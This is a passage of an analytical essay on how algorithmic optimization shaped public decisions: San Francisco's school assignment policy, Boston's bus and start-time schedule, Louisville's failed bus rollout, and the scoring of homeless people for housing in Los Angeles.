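| Policy | Black children at high-poverty schools | Latino children at high-poverty schools | Black children with a top-three program | White children with a top-three program |
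|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 2018–19 results | 26% | 29% | 94% | 85% |
| Zones | 16% | 26% | 67% | 50% |
| Zones with reserves | 20% | 9% | 57% | 55% |
| Citywide choice with new priorities | 9% | 11% | 92% | 56% |

By the board's measure of diversity, zones with reserves worked very well for Latino children but much less well for Black children, who also lost more choice than any other group in the table. The overall figure barely reflects this because Black children made up only about 5% of applicants. The citywide system would have kept far more Black children out of high-poverty schools and given almost all of them a program they wanted, but their average trip would have been 2.2 miles, compared with 1.3 under zones with reserves.

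Allman and colleagues said that the citywide system might be preferable if the purpose of diversity was to keep minority children out of high-poverty schools, and that zones with reserves might be preferable if the district wanted to avoid dissatisfied parents and falling enrolment. Under the citywide system, 19% of children from better-off blocks would have gone to a school at least three miles away that they had ranked fifth or lower, compared with 7% under zones with reserves. Keeping these families in the public schools was not one of the board's three stated goals, but the district's funding depends on enrolment.

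The team presented the trade-offs to the board, which said that diversity was its most important goal. On December 8, 2020, the board approved a policy based on zones with reserves, with the zones to be drawn later. Each zone's share of children eligible for free or reduced-price lunch had to be within 15% of the district average.

Lo, Mentzer, Ashlagi and colleagues published the final study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on November 2, 2026. According to its abstract, which the economist Alvin Roth reproduces in *School choice in San Francisco* (2026), citywide choice with both reserves and a priority based on distance could reduce segregation even further than zones, but would be less predictable. Lo and colleagues conclude that "no policy dominates another policy", so someone still has to decide which goal to compromise.

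### Six years of postponement

Stanford (2021) expected the new policy to be fully in place for the 2022–23 school year. A year later, the Stanford researchers expected it to start in 2024–25. In October 2022 the district postponed it to 2026–27, explaining in *Extending Student Assignment Policy Timeline by One Year to 2026-27* (SFUSD, 2022) that the zones had to reflect its priorities and its decisions about schools and programs. According to SFUSD's *October 2024 Update* (2024), the policy was still on track, but six months later the district announced that it would not start in 2026–27. Maxwell (2026), in *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System*, blames the pandemic, administrative problems and budget deficits.

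The zones also had problems, which staff described to the board in August 2026 after several years of drawing maps. According to SFUSD's *Study Session 1 Recap* (2026), the goals competed with one another, and diversity was hard to change through assignment rules alone. Even large zones couldn't guarantee every child a seat close to home unless the district also moved some programs. About 40% of elementary seats were in citywide or language programs, which aren't tied to a neighbourhood.

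The staff expected less diversity than the simulations had predicted. They may have been right, since the simulated families never left the district or changed their minds about a school. But in the simulations, zones alone did little for diversity and most of the improvement came from the reserves, so difficulty in drawing diverse zones doesn't prove that the whole policy would have failed.

Part of the problem was asking people to state their goals before they had seen any maps. Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer later observed in *Optimization Meets Participation* that people often struggle to say what they want from zones until they see which zones are possible. The board had approved a policy without a map, and staff then had to find a map that satisfied everything in the policy.

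### The vote for Option C

By October 2026 the board had dropped Option A, a system of small zones, leaving two forms of neighbourhood assignment. Under Option B, families who applied by the deadline would have a guaranteed seat at their neighbourhood school but could apply to any other school in the city. Under Option C, every family would have that guarantee, even if it missed the deadline, but could otherwise apply only to citywide programs such as language immersion and schools that run from kindergarten to grade 8.

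In a district survey of nearly 3,000 people, 72% said Option B would meet their needs and 48% said Option C would. On October 13 the board voted 5 to 2 for Option C, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*.

Superintendent Maria Su, who backed the change, said that families shouldn't have to "roll the dice", according to KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026). Jaime Huling, the board's vice president, said that the lottery's complexity was driving families away and that the district needed full schools with predictable staffing. Supporters also argued on grounds of equality that families with time and resources used the lottery to reach stronger schools, while the schools they avoided lost pupils and money. Board member Matt Alexander said the lottery gave some families a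 way out without fixing the schools they left behind.

Alida Fisher and Supriya Ray voted no. Before the vote, Fisher had said no system would succeed unless the district dealt with unequal resources. Many parents feared that Option C would trap children from poorer families, particularly in the city's southeast, in schools with fewer programs and staff. Roberto Guzman Rivera, a parent at Guadalupe Elementary, pointed to absenteeism, suspensions and poor reading among Black and brown pupils and asked why the district wasn't working on those. Coleman Advocates, a group that campaigns for children in San Francisco, wanted town halls where families could say what they needed, in addition to the survey.

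Both sides therefore agreed that schools in the southeast were worse off, but disagreed about whether to improve them before limiting choice. Option C takes little away from families there if the district improves those schools first or at the same time, but if the money doesn't come, they will have lost their main way to attend better schools. The district says it plans to invest first in the neighbourhoods it has served worst, but its record since 2020 gives parents some reason to want the improvements before they give up the choice.

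The vote "sets a direction" (SFUSD, 2026) and isn't the final policy. Staff still have to draw the attendance areas, write tie-breakers for the citywide programs and prepare an investment plan. The final vote is due on April 13, 2027, and the first children would start under the new system in the 2028–29 school year.

### Which San Francisco should the optimizer have served?

The 2020 board set the Stanford team's goals, and the team served that board well. The researchers don't deserve blame for not anticipating what a different board would want in 2026. At least three of the members who voted in October (Huling, Parag Gupta and Ray) joined after the 2024 election.

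The new board still wants predictability and proximity, but diversity no longer comes first. In 2020 the researchers considered assigning children automatically to their neighbourhood school and letting them apply elsewhere, much like Option B. They dropped the idea because early simulations showed no improvement in diversity. Option C allows less choice, so those results don't apply to it directly. But if zones of four to six schools are generally too small to overcome segregated neighbourhoods, areas with one school each will probably do worse on diversity.

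The sitting board has the best claim to set the objective because it is elected, and it can replace an earlier board's policy. The team's program could also be set to pursue the sitting board's objective, since the limits on diversity and distance are inputs that anyone can change. The district's program, however, still follows the 2011 board's policy and will until 2028, almost ten years after the board resolved to replace it. The delay has protected families from rules that change with every election, but it has also kept in place a system that the board had judged a failure.

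The survey doesn't establish that Option B would have been the better choice, because respondents didn't have to pick one option. The percentages add up to 120, so at least 20% must have said that both would meet their needs. Option B also offers an individual family almost everything that Option C does, plus the chance to apply elsewhere, so more people would probably find it acceptable even if the board was right. The board's case for Option C rests on what happens to a school when other families leave it, and a question about a family's own needs doesn't measure that. Robertson and Salehi made the same objection to adding up rankings. Still, about half the respondents didn't think Option C would work for them, which is a serious warning for a district that already loses many applicants.

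The respondents are also not the people the policy will affect most. Current pupils will keep their places, and the children who will start kindergarten in 2028 are now about three years old. In August the board had asked staff for a plan to reach families it doesn't often hear from, including those who had left the district or never applied.

Past applications give some evidence about families who applied but don't answer surveys. In parts of the east and southeast, very few families list their local school first, and in 2017 about three-quarters of the children who had priority because they lived in low-scoring tracts enrolled in schools outside those tracts. This suggests Option C would take away something many of them use. But one board member observed in August that while families in some neighbourhoods apply elsewhere out of preference, others do so to get out of a neglected school.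 If these families mainly want a good school nearby, as the African American Parent Advisory Council did, the same applications support the investment that is supposed to come with Option C.

Before April, the board could learn more by running Option C through the kind of simulation its predecessor saw in 2020, with separate results for Black and Latino children and for families in the southeast. It should also ask for a version in which the promised investment never arrives. The simulations can't settle how much diversity is worth, but they would show members who is likely to lose out in exchange for predictability. The board's membership may also have changed by then, because three seats were up for election in November (Boehm 2026, *Meet the S.F. school board candidates*), and two changed votes would be enough to overturn the October majority.

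## School start times and buses in Boston and Louisville

Boston dropped a new schedule of school start times in 16 days, while San Francisco took almost six years to drop its school assignment policy. On December 6, 2017, Boston's School Committee unanimously adopted a list of goals for the schedule, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a program that could find start times to meet them. The goals did not include keeping disruption small, and on December 22 the superintendent withdrew the new times because they would disrupt too many families.

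### Why staggered start times save buses

A bus that drops children at one school can go on to collect pupils for another, as long as the second school starts late enough. Suppose a district has to make 300 bus trips each morning, and each bus has time for one trip before each start time:

| Trips for 7:30 schools | Trips for 8:30 schools | Trips for 9:30 schools | Buses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
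| 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 90 | 140 | 70 | 140 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The busiest start time determines how many buses the district needs. Boston's situation in 2017 was like the one in the second row. Boston Public Schools' *Transportation Challenge*, the web page for a contest seeking outside help, explains that more buses served schools at 8:30 than at 7:30 or 9:30, and that many buses therefore made only one or two trips a morning. Transport cost the district $110 million in the 2016 fiscal year, or 11% of its budget.

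These savings depend on some schools starting early and others late. If a district moves its high schools out of the earliest slot, it has to put younger children there or pay for more buses.

Boston's start times mostly dated from 1990, when a policy divided the schools among the three times, with a rotation every five years. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, report that nobody enforced the rotation. Rotating would have shared out the bad start times, much as Lodi and colleagues proposed for ambulances, but it would also have disrupted every family's mornings every five years.

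By 2017, about 74% of high school pupils started before 8:00, and poorer pupils were more likely to have the earliest starts. Puberty shifts the body clock, so teenagers find it hard to fall asleep early, and the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that their school day start no earlier than 8:30.

### Finding the routes

Dimitris Bertsimas, an MIT professor, and his doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin won the contest. Their program first works out the bus routes for a given set of start times:

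1. It assigns each child to a stop within an allowed walking distance, using as few stops as it can.
2. It joins each school's stops into trips, with a limit on how long any child may ride. It does this several times, so that each school has a few alternative sets of trips. Some sets have fewer but longer trips than others.
3. It picks one set for each school so that the district as a whole needs as few buses as possible.
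4. It assigns the trips to particular buses.

The third step produces much of the gain. Each school on its own would do best with the fewest trips, but long trips are hard to combine. One bus can serve two schools in a row only if

a₁ + u + d + T ≤ a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the times at which it has to reach the two schools, u is the time it spends at the first, d is the drive to the first stop of the next trip, and T is the length of that trip. Say a bus arrives at 7:20, stays 10 minutes and drives 12 minutes to its next stop. If the next trip takes 35 minutes, it reaches the second school at 8:17, in time for an 8:20 arrival. If the trip takes 45 minutes, it arrives at 8:27, so the second school needs another bus. In simulated districts, giving the program two sets of trips per school to choose from improved the result by 20% compared with using the best set for each school alone.

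Unloading a bus takes about three minutes, but in Boston the team required buses to arrive 10 or 15 minutes before school started. This margin made it less likely that one late trip would delay the next.

The routes that district staff had worked out by hand needed 650 buses. The program's routes needed 530, which would have saved an estimated $10–15 million a year. The district removed only 50 buses in the first year to keep the transition smooth.

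### Start times as a weighted sum

Choosing the start times is much harder. With ten possible times for each of 125 schools, there are 10¹²⁵ schedules, and the researchers couldn't work out bus routes for each one. They used a proxy based on pairs of schools. For any two trips, let g be the idle or empty time between them and G the longest gap worth considering. The cost of the pair is

−(G − g)/G if one bus can make both trips and g is less than G, and 0 otherwise

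If G is 30 minutes, two trips with a gap of 6 minutes score −0.8 and two with a gap of 24 minutes score −0.2. Lower is better, so the program favours start times that let buses go almost straight from one school to the next. Adding up these scores for all the trips of two schools gives a total for each pair of start times. This formula alone leaves too few schools with early and late starts, so the researchers added a term that lowers the total when start times are more spread out.

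Other goals enter in the same form. Some penalize a single school's start time, such as a high school starting before 8:00. Others involve pairs of schools. For instance, the district didn't want large neighbouring high schools to let out together, because the crowds at nearby public transport stops could be unsafe. Equity between two groups of schools also fits if it is measured as the squared difference between the groups' average penalties, because multiplying out the square gives terms that each involve one or two schools.

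The full objective is a weighted sum:

minimize η₁C₁ + η₂C₂ + …

Each C is the cost for one goal, added up over schools and pairs of schools, and each η is that goal's weight. The program picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while holding the rest fixed, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. It then starts again from other schedules and keeps the best result, which may not be the best possible.

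When the researchers let the program change start times to save buses, it found a schedule that needed only 450 buses. For the first time, the district could see how changing start times would affect its transport costs.

### From a consultation to a list of goals

In the fall of 2016, the district had begun to ask people what they wanted. In a survey, parents and school staff rated every start time between 7:00 and 9:30 on a scale of 1 to 7. By November 2017 the district had heard from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff, according to Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a set of slides for the School Committee. The slides also list about 20,000 people "engaged," but that total seems to include more than 10,000 website views.

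To combine the answers, the researchers rescaled each person's scores so that their favourite time counted as 1 and their least favourite as 0. This keeps people who dislike everything from distorting the average, but it also discards information about how much a bad time would hurt, so a parent who would lose a job over a 7:15 start counts the same as one who would find it annoying. The district chose to count parents' answers twice as much as those of staff.

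Schools with more disadvantaged pupils had lower response rates. The researchers added three imaginary parents to every school, each with the average views of all surveyed parents, so that a handful of replies wouldn't decide a school's score. This made little difference at a school with 76 replies, but if only three parents replied, half of the parents' score came from the survey-wide average, to which disadvantaged schools had contributed less. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that the survey couldn't show whether richer and poorer households, with their different work schedules, wanted different times for their younger children.

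The district soon stopped trying to maximize satisfaction. Start times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular overall, but the slides show a large elementary school where every possible time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. On the researchers' trade-off curve, each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. The slides quote a parent who suggested taking parents' preferences "largely off the table", and the district mostly did so. The main exception was schools with many special education pupils, whose preferences the program still considered.

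Instead, the district used broader themes from its meetings and surveys. Bertsimas and colleagues list four goals for the district to pursue equitably: start as many high school pupils as possible after 8:00, dismiss as few elementary pupils as possible after 4:00, give priority to schools with high special education needs, and reinvest transport savings in classrooms. Superintendent Tommy Chang's list, reported in the Dorchester Reporter's *Outcry over start times at BPS meeting in Mattapan*, also included before- and after-school programs, which people had asked for at the meetings. A schedule can't provide these programs, and earlier dismissal increases the need for them.

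The group that worked on the plan included two members of the School Committee, parents, pupils, principals and the president of the teachers' union. All seven School Committee members then voted for the policy, which required future start times to optimize the adopted goals.

They did not have to agree on the weights. Bertsimas and colleagues write that the district determined these, which seems to have meant its staff. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district picked a schedule that the researchers labelled "Optimal", though other weights would have made other schedules optimal.

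### The schedule of December 2017

The schedule did very well by the district's own goals. It reduced the share of high school pupils starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils dismissed after 4:00 from 33% to 15%.

The new schedule also evened out start times between racial groups. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, reports the district's analysis in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, published in The Regulatory Review. Under the old schedule, white pupils were the only group whose most common start time was between 8:00 and 9:00, and only 39% of them had one in that range. The new schedule gave a start in that range to about 54% of pupils in each major racial and ethnic group.

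Estimates of the savings vary widely. Bertsimas and colleagues say the plan would have freed as much as $18 million for classrooms. A later paper, *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, gives $12 million a year on top of what the new routes had already saved. Goodman puts the forgone savings at up to $15 million. Parents at one public meeting heard a much lower estimate of $5 million to $10 million for the new routes and times together, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *At BPS bell time meetings, pleas for compassion and incorporating feedback*. Some of the difference may come from different starting points, since the district was still running many more buses than the routing program needed.

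To achieve this, 105 of the 125 schools would have had to change their start times, according to NBC Boston. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) gives the figure as 84%. The median change would have been one hour, and some schools would have moved by two hours or more. Michelle Wu, then president of the City Council and now mayor, had her office compile a spreadsheet of each school's change, which interested parents more than the citywide percentages did.

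### Who objected

Jovani Fox, a single parent, had a five-year-old at a school whose start time would move from 9:30 to 7:15 a.m. She told a public meeting that her daughter would have to get up at 5 a.m. and that she would have to pay for care from dismissal at 1:15 until 6 p.m. Alan Gentle, a father in Mattapan, a mostly Black neighbourhood, said his three children would have three different start and dismissal times.

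More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the schedule, and about 80 testified against it. Protesters carried signs that read "Families over algorithms". Five city councillors, including Wu, asked the School Committee for a better plan and a year's delay.

Some schools objected by appealing to the district's own goals. Mildred Avenue, a K-8 school in Mattapan, was to start at 9:30 instead of 7:30 and let out at 4:00. A teacher pointed out that this would bring the school close to breaking the rule about late dismissals, which it currently met easily.

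The Henderson Inclusion School in Dorchester takes pupils from kindergarten to grade 12, and about 42% of its 852 pupils have special needs. Its start time would move from 8:30 to 7:15, although the policy favoured both later starts for teenagers and priority for pupils with special needs. Officials said that early buses were more reliable and that they thought an earlier start would be better for these pupils. The parents at the meeting disagreed. The priority for special needs, which had sounded uncontroversial, didn't determine whether these pupils should start earlier or later.

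Civil rights groups also opposed the schedule, even though it gave each racial group an equal share of the popular times. In a joint letter, the president of the NAACP's Boston branch and the education director of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights argued that parents of color more often have low-wage jobs with little flexibility. These parents, they wrote, would find it harder to rearrange their work around a school day that ended at 1:15 or 1:55, or to pay for care afterwards. The survey had left a similar question about income and work schedules unanswered.

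Chang admitted at the Mattapan meeting that the consultation "was not deep enough". Three days later he dropped the new times, but not the policy itself. In a letter reprinted in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that the schedule would have met the district's academic goals but caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The teachers' union welcomed the decision but noted that it would disappoint both families who had looked forward to later high school starts and schools stuck with a 9:30 start.

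### What the objective left out

The adopted goals discouraged elementary schools from letting out after 4:00 but not from letting out at 1:15. High schools had to leave the early slots, and other schools had to fill those slots if the district wanted to save buses. Elementary schools could fill them without any penalty under the two goals about time.

The objective also did not include how much a school's start time changed. Suppose one bus serves three schools of equal size, so one school must start at 7:30, one at 8:30 and one at 9:30. A high school that starts before 8:00 adds a penalty of 5 points. An elementary school that starts at 9:30 lets out after 4:00, which adds a penalty of 3 points.

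| Schedule | High school | Elementary A | Elementary B | Points | Total hours of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current times | 7:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | 8 | 0 |
| Swap | 9:30 | 8:30 | 7:30 | 0 | 4 |
| Shuffle | 9:30 | 7:30 | 8:30 | 0 | 4 |
| Small change | 8:30 | 7:30 | 9:30 | 3 | 2 |

A program that counts only the points will choose either the swap or the shuffle, which score the same. If it also subtracts a penalty of w points for each hour that a school's start time moves, the small change is the best schedule when w is between 1.5 and 2.5, and keeping the current times is best when w is above 2.5. If the penalty instead rises with the square of the hours each school moves, the shuffle always beats the swap, because it moves two elementary schools by an hour each rather than one by two hours.

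The Boston program could have handled either version. In their technical appendix, Bertsimas and colleagues list a penalty for changing a school's current start time among the possibilities they explored with the district, and say it can take any form. The program could also have used its penalties for pairs of schools to help families like Alan Gentle's, by counting a large gap between two schools' start times against a schedule in proportion to the number of families with children at both. The district may have left disruption out because the meetings had asked people what a good schedule would look like, and few people think to mention the disruption of switching to it before they know that their own school's time will change.

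There is a good argument against giving much weight to the disruption caused by changing start times. Doing so protects whoever already has the best times, and in Boston the existing times were worse for poor teenagers. Goodman concedes that more stability would have meant less equity. The disruption is also partly temporary, since most families eventually adjust, while early starts harm each new class of teenagers.

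The NAACP's objection complicates this argument. If poor families find it hardest to adapt, a schedule that is fairer once it is in place can still burden them most during the change. Some of that burden would continue afterwards, because a parent who has to pay for care from 1:15 onwards would have to pay every year.

The district might have caused less disruption without giving up its goals by introducing the schedule more slowly. Families had about nine months' notice, and the councillors asked for a year before any changes. The district had already moved gradually with its buses, removing 50 although the program's results showed it could remove 120.

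### Did the community agree?

Bertsimas and colleagues conclude by arguing that an algorithm lets leaders decide by "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" rather than by the whims of special interest groups. They have some reason to worry about such groups. When a district changes start times one school at a time, the most vocal and best-connected schools tend to benefit, and Boston's old times had lasted for decades.

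But the community had agreed on much less than a standard. People at the meetings broadly supported later high school starts and earlier elementary dismissals, but that didn't settle how many five-year-olds should start at 7:15 to make those possible. Lindblom considered a policy good if people who disagreed about goals could still accept it. Boston had roughly the reverse, since people generally agreed on the goals but many wouldn't accept the schedule.

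Goodman sees the episode as a political failure that the public blamed on the algorithm. The district had held 17 meetings, but it hadn't shown people clearly how its goals would affect their own mornings, or let them experiment with the program. She suggests involving the public repeatedly while the schedule is still a draft. She also wants a way for a family or neighbourhood to see how changing its own result would affect everyone else. She acknowledges that too many families might have rejected the change no matter how well the district explained it.

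Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, changed his mind about the affair. On the day Chang withdrew the schedule, Ito and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union published an article that blamed the city's political process and defended the algorithm. The researchers then asked to meet Ito and Crockford, and showed them a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of the protesters were white, although white families made up only about 15% of the school population. Ito argues in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that people would have agreed the new schedule was better overall if they had understood what it was optimizing.

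The photograph is good evidence that the loudest protesters didn't represent the district's families, but not that the other families supported the schedule. About 100 people came to the Mattapan meeting, where parents and teachers criticized the plan for nearly three hours, and the NAACP also opposed it. Disadvantaged schools had been underrepresented in the survey too, so neither side could be very confident about what families at those schools wanted.

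Ito's prediction is hard to test, because the schedule's opponents included people who accepted its goals. At the Mattapan meeting, nobody disputed that high school pupils would benefit from starting later. Ito also says the researchers could have added constraints to prevent extreme results such as a 1:30 dismissal, which means the schedule itself needed fixing as well as the explanation. He praises an online simulation that the *Boston Globe* published afterwards, which let readers trade off cost, parents' preferences and pupils' health. By his description, it didn't let them vary how much the schools' start times changed.

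Bertsimas took a view similar to Ito's. K-12 Dive reports that he told an audience, "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture". Martin was more cautious about the program's role. In MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools*, he said that an algorithm "cannot choose your policy" but can narrow the options to the good ones. This is right if the objective includes everything that makes an option good. In the three-school example, a program that counts only the points would have discarded the small change before anyone could consider it.

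### What Boston kept and what it measures now

Boston kept the new bus routes. According to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019), buses drove a million fewer miles in the first year, and the district put the $5 million it saved into classrooms. MuckRock gives the district's estimate as $3–5 million and notes that the figure is hard to determine because enrollment and pupils' needs change at the same time. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes, so the savings don't seem to have come from longer trips.

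Many buses were still late, and in 2019 a new superintendent, Brenda Cassellius, expressed concern and planned a full review of the system. A smaller fleet has fewer spare buses to cover for a delay, but Boston also has heavy traffic, and the available figures don't separate the two causes.

The district has since returned to something like the 1990 plan. Almost all schools now start at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that most buses can make three trips each morning, according to the City of Boston's *Next Steps to Build on Boston Public Schools Transportation Progress Announcement*. The city now judges the bus system mainly by the share of morning trips that arrive on time, which reached 94% in March 2025.

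The state helped choose that measure. In June 2022, while Massachusetts was considering whether to take over the district, Boston signed an improvement plan with the state's education department that set a target of 95% of buses arriving on time. A state mandate thus gave the district a numerical objective within five years of its own committee's vote.

Punctuality is a very different objective, because a bus that brings teenagers to school at 7:20 for a 7:30 start counts as a success even though the 2017 policy was meant to end such early starts. Punctuality also conflicts with using as few buses as possible, because tight schedules leave no time to recover from delays. To create more slack, the district decided in 2025 to warn families and then take children off a route if they hadn't used the bus for ten school days in a row. It expected this to affect nearly 1,000 pupils, who could get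 their places back on request.

The City of Boston's *Getting Our Future Out of Traffic* reports that even with 94% of trips on time, about 1,500 of the 20,000 pupils who ride the bus (7.5%) arrived late each day. The city's measure counts trips, so a late bus carrying 50 children counts the same as one carrying five. To speed up the buses, the city has tested AI-supported traffic signals that give them priority at six junctions. Part of the appeal may be that this could make buses more punctual without changing anyone's start time.

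### Louisville goes ahead

Louisville, Kentucky, carried out the kind of change that Boston had abandoned. Its school district, Jefferson County Public Schools, was short of bus drivers. It hired AlphaRoute, a company founded by MIT graduates (according to the local television station WHAS11), to redraw routes and start times so that the district would need fewer drivers. The district replaced its two start times with nine, ranging from 7:40 to 10:40 a.m., WDRB reported. The changes took effect on August 9, 2023, together with a new plan for choosing schools. Buses ran hours late that day, and the last children got home shortly before 10 p.m.

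Many of the faults were in the execution. Louisville Public Media's *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout the result of sprawling central office* (2024) summarizes a 248-page audit that the school board commissioned. The auditors found that AlphaRoute had missed thousands of pupils' stops, including those for almost two entire schools. When the company asked how many seconds to allow at each stop, a district employee answered "60?", but it allowed 30. Managers ignored staff who warned that the routes wouldn't work. AlphaRoute told Louisville Public Media (2024) that fewer than 100 pupils had lacked a stop. It also said that it had delivered final routes in May, but that the district requested a new solution with new data in June. The auditors replied that the May files were incomplete.

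Even without these errors, the Louisville program would have had a poor objective. It planned for many pupils to arrive only five minutes before school started, while Boston's researchers had insisted on 10 or 15. Minimizing the number of drivers favors schedules with little spare time unless a constraint requires more.

The board also had little chance to weigh the goals against each other. Prismatic Services' audit, *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, describes three interdependent projects. The board approved the school choice plan in June 2022, and staff later presented the new start times as a necessary consequence of it. The auditors objected that this kept the board and the public from making a considered decision. In April 2024 the board cut buses for magnet schools, which draw students from across the district, although the auditors had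 warned that this would be inequitable.

In June 2026 the state auditor found that the district still lacked "a current and cohesive plan that outlines district priorities and goals", according to the Kentucky Auditor's *Auditor Ball Releases JCPS Special Examination Outlining a Roadmap for the Future* (2026). Horsley (2026) explains in *Kentucky auditor releases special examination of JCPS after GOP lawmakers requested it* that a Republican legislature ordered the examination and a Republican auditor carried it out. The finding concerns the whole district, not just its buses, but it fits what happened in 2023. Transport staff had estimated that the school choice plan would need 100 more bus routes, and the plan's designers worked without any limit on the number of routes, while AlphaRoute's job was to make do with fewer drivers.

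## Supportive housing in Los Angeles: scoring who comes first

In Los Angeles, staff make a new decision each time a subsidised flat for homeless people comes free, whereas Boston and Louisville each drew up one schedule for a whole school district. Most of the people waiting for a flat don't get one. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), a joint city-county agency, has run the ranking that guides these decisions, and it worked with researchers for several years on a better one. In 2026 the county withdrew its funding from LAHSA, the federal government suspended the agency, and the city asked to place people in its own flats.

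### One list for 85 cities

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) funds homeless services through about 400 regional partnerships called Continuums of Care. According to CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement*, a research report on the Los Angeles assessment, HUD has since 2012 required communities it funds to use coordinated entry, which means assessing everyone in a standard way and offering housing to the most vulnerable first. The Los Angeles Continuum covers the county and 85 of its cities, but not Long Beach, Glendale and Pasadena, which have their own.

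The previous approach favoured whoever was best at dealing with the housing bureaucracy, as Marc Tousignant of the nonprofit Enterprise Community Partners explained in KCRW's *Karen Bass introduces new system for homeless housing*. People with severe mental illness, for example, were unlikely to get housing this way.

The system offers three levels of help. Permanent supportive housing is a subsidised home with support services and no time limit. Rapid rehousing is a short-term rent subsidy. Everyone else gets services only. An estimated 69,144 people were homeless in the Los Angeles area on any given day in 2022, and a later inventory listed only about 28,600 permanent homes, many of them already occupied.

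### The VI-SPDAT

Los Angeles chose to rank people with a questionnaire from the consultancy OrgCode called the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT. More than a quarter of the country's Continuums reported using it. Its 35 questions cover matters such as disabilities and past housing, and the answers add up to a score from 0 to 17. People who scored 8 or more had priority for supportive housing, those who scored 4 to 7 were recommended for rapid rehousing, and those who scored below 4 qualified for services only. A case manager then decided on the match.

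*Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) points out that neither the cut-offs nor the points for each answer were based on data about what happened to people after they got help. The cut-offs also didn't account for supply. If 500 people score 8 or more and 100 flats come free, the cut-off doesn't determine which 400 go without. In 2020 OrgCode itself called for alternatives to the tool.

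The people who used the questionnaire also rated it poorly. In 2020 the CESTTRR researchers surveyed 45 service providers, and only 13% thought it worked "very well" for white clients, compared with 6% for Black clients, 5% for Native American clients and 4% for Latino clients. The gap between white and Black clients amounts to about three respondents, so the survey is weak evidence of racial bias and better evidence that staff distrusted the tool for everyone.

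In 2018, a LAHSA committee found that Black people made up 9% of the county's population but 40% of its homeless population. The system housed them at the same rate as other groups, but those who moved into supportive housing returned to homelessness more often. An agency that checked only who got housing would have missed this difference. A better questionnaire might not have closed the gap, because the gap appeared after people moved in. The buildings, the services or the way landlords treated their tenants may have mattered more than the ranking.

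### Danger, benefit and empty flats

The VI-SPDAT rule assumes that the people in most danger should get the most support. To see what else an agency might want, take an invented case in which one supportive flat and one rent subsidy are available and three people are waiting:

| | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death, hospital or jail within a year without housing | 60% | 40% | 15% |
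| Chance of leaving homelessness with services only | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance with a rent subsidy | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| Chance with a supportive flat | 40% | 75% | 80% |
| Weeks until ready to move in | 16 | 8 | 1 |

Each of Das's three bases for ranking people would give the flat to a different person. Ana has the greatest need, Ben would improve the most, and Cal would be in the best condition afterwards. An agency that mainly wants to avoid vacancies would also choose Cal, because he has his documents ready.

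If Ana gets the flat and Ben the subsidy, as the VI-SPDAT rule suggests, the expected number of people who leave homelessness is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.4, or 1.1. If Ben gets the flat and Cal the subsidy, it is 0.1 + 0.75 + 0.7, or 1.55. No other assignment gives a higher total, but this one leaves Ana with services only.

Who gains most also depends on which outcome the agency measures. Suppose a flat halves anyone's risk of dying, being hospitalized or going to jail. Ana's risk then falls by 30 percentage points, Ben's by 20 and Cal's by 7.5, so Ana, who is in the most danger, also gains the most. Much of the conflict between need and benefit disappears in this case if the agency measures serious harm instead of exits from homelessness.

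### Nineteen questions

The CESTTRR project, which ran from March 2020 to May 2023, still aimed to find the people in most danger but tried to measure that danger better. LAHSA and a group of charitable funders set its goals after the committee's report. The researchers worked with an advisory board of 20 people, most of whom had been homeless, and with a planning group of about 15 that included LAHSA and the county's mental health department.

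These groups first helped decide what the score should predict. They chose "adverse events" in county records, such as jail, hospitalization, psychiatric holds and death. The researchers then looked for the questions that best predicted these events with the least bias. Community members thought the first version was too short and left out important topics, so the researchers revised it to 19 questions. Board members rewrote questions they found unclear, stigmatizing or likely to revive trauma. They voted on alternative wordings and tested the results in role-plays.

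Nine agencies tried the new tool with 18 case managers and 49 clients. Clients were comfortable with the wording, and case managers liked the shorter form. The pilot tested whether people could use the tool and would accept it, so it provides little evidence about whether flats go to the right people under the new ranking.

People who had been homeless helped choose the outcome, which gave them more say than the public had in Boston's consultation on start times, where staff set the weights after the public contributed broad themes. But the outcome is still a proxy. Jail records reflect police activity as well as how much danger a person is in, so a heavily policed group may look more vulnerable than another group in equal danger. A woman hiding from a violent partner may not appear in any of these records, and providers had already said that the old tool worked badly for victims of domestic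 violence, among others.

CESTTRR also warned that "fair prioritization is not the same as fair allocation of resources". Some people with low scores may need supportive housing, and some with high scores may manage with a rent subsidy. The researchers left it to the community to decide how to use the scores to assign housing.

### Putting a price on a flat

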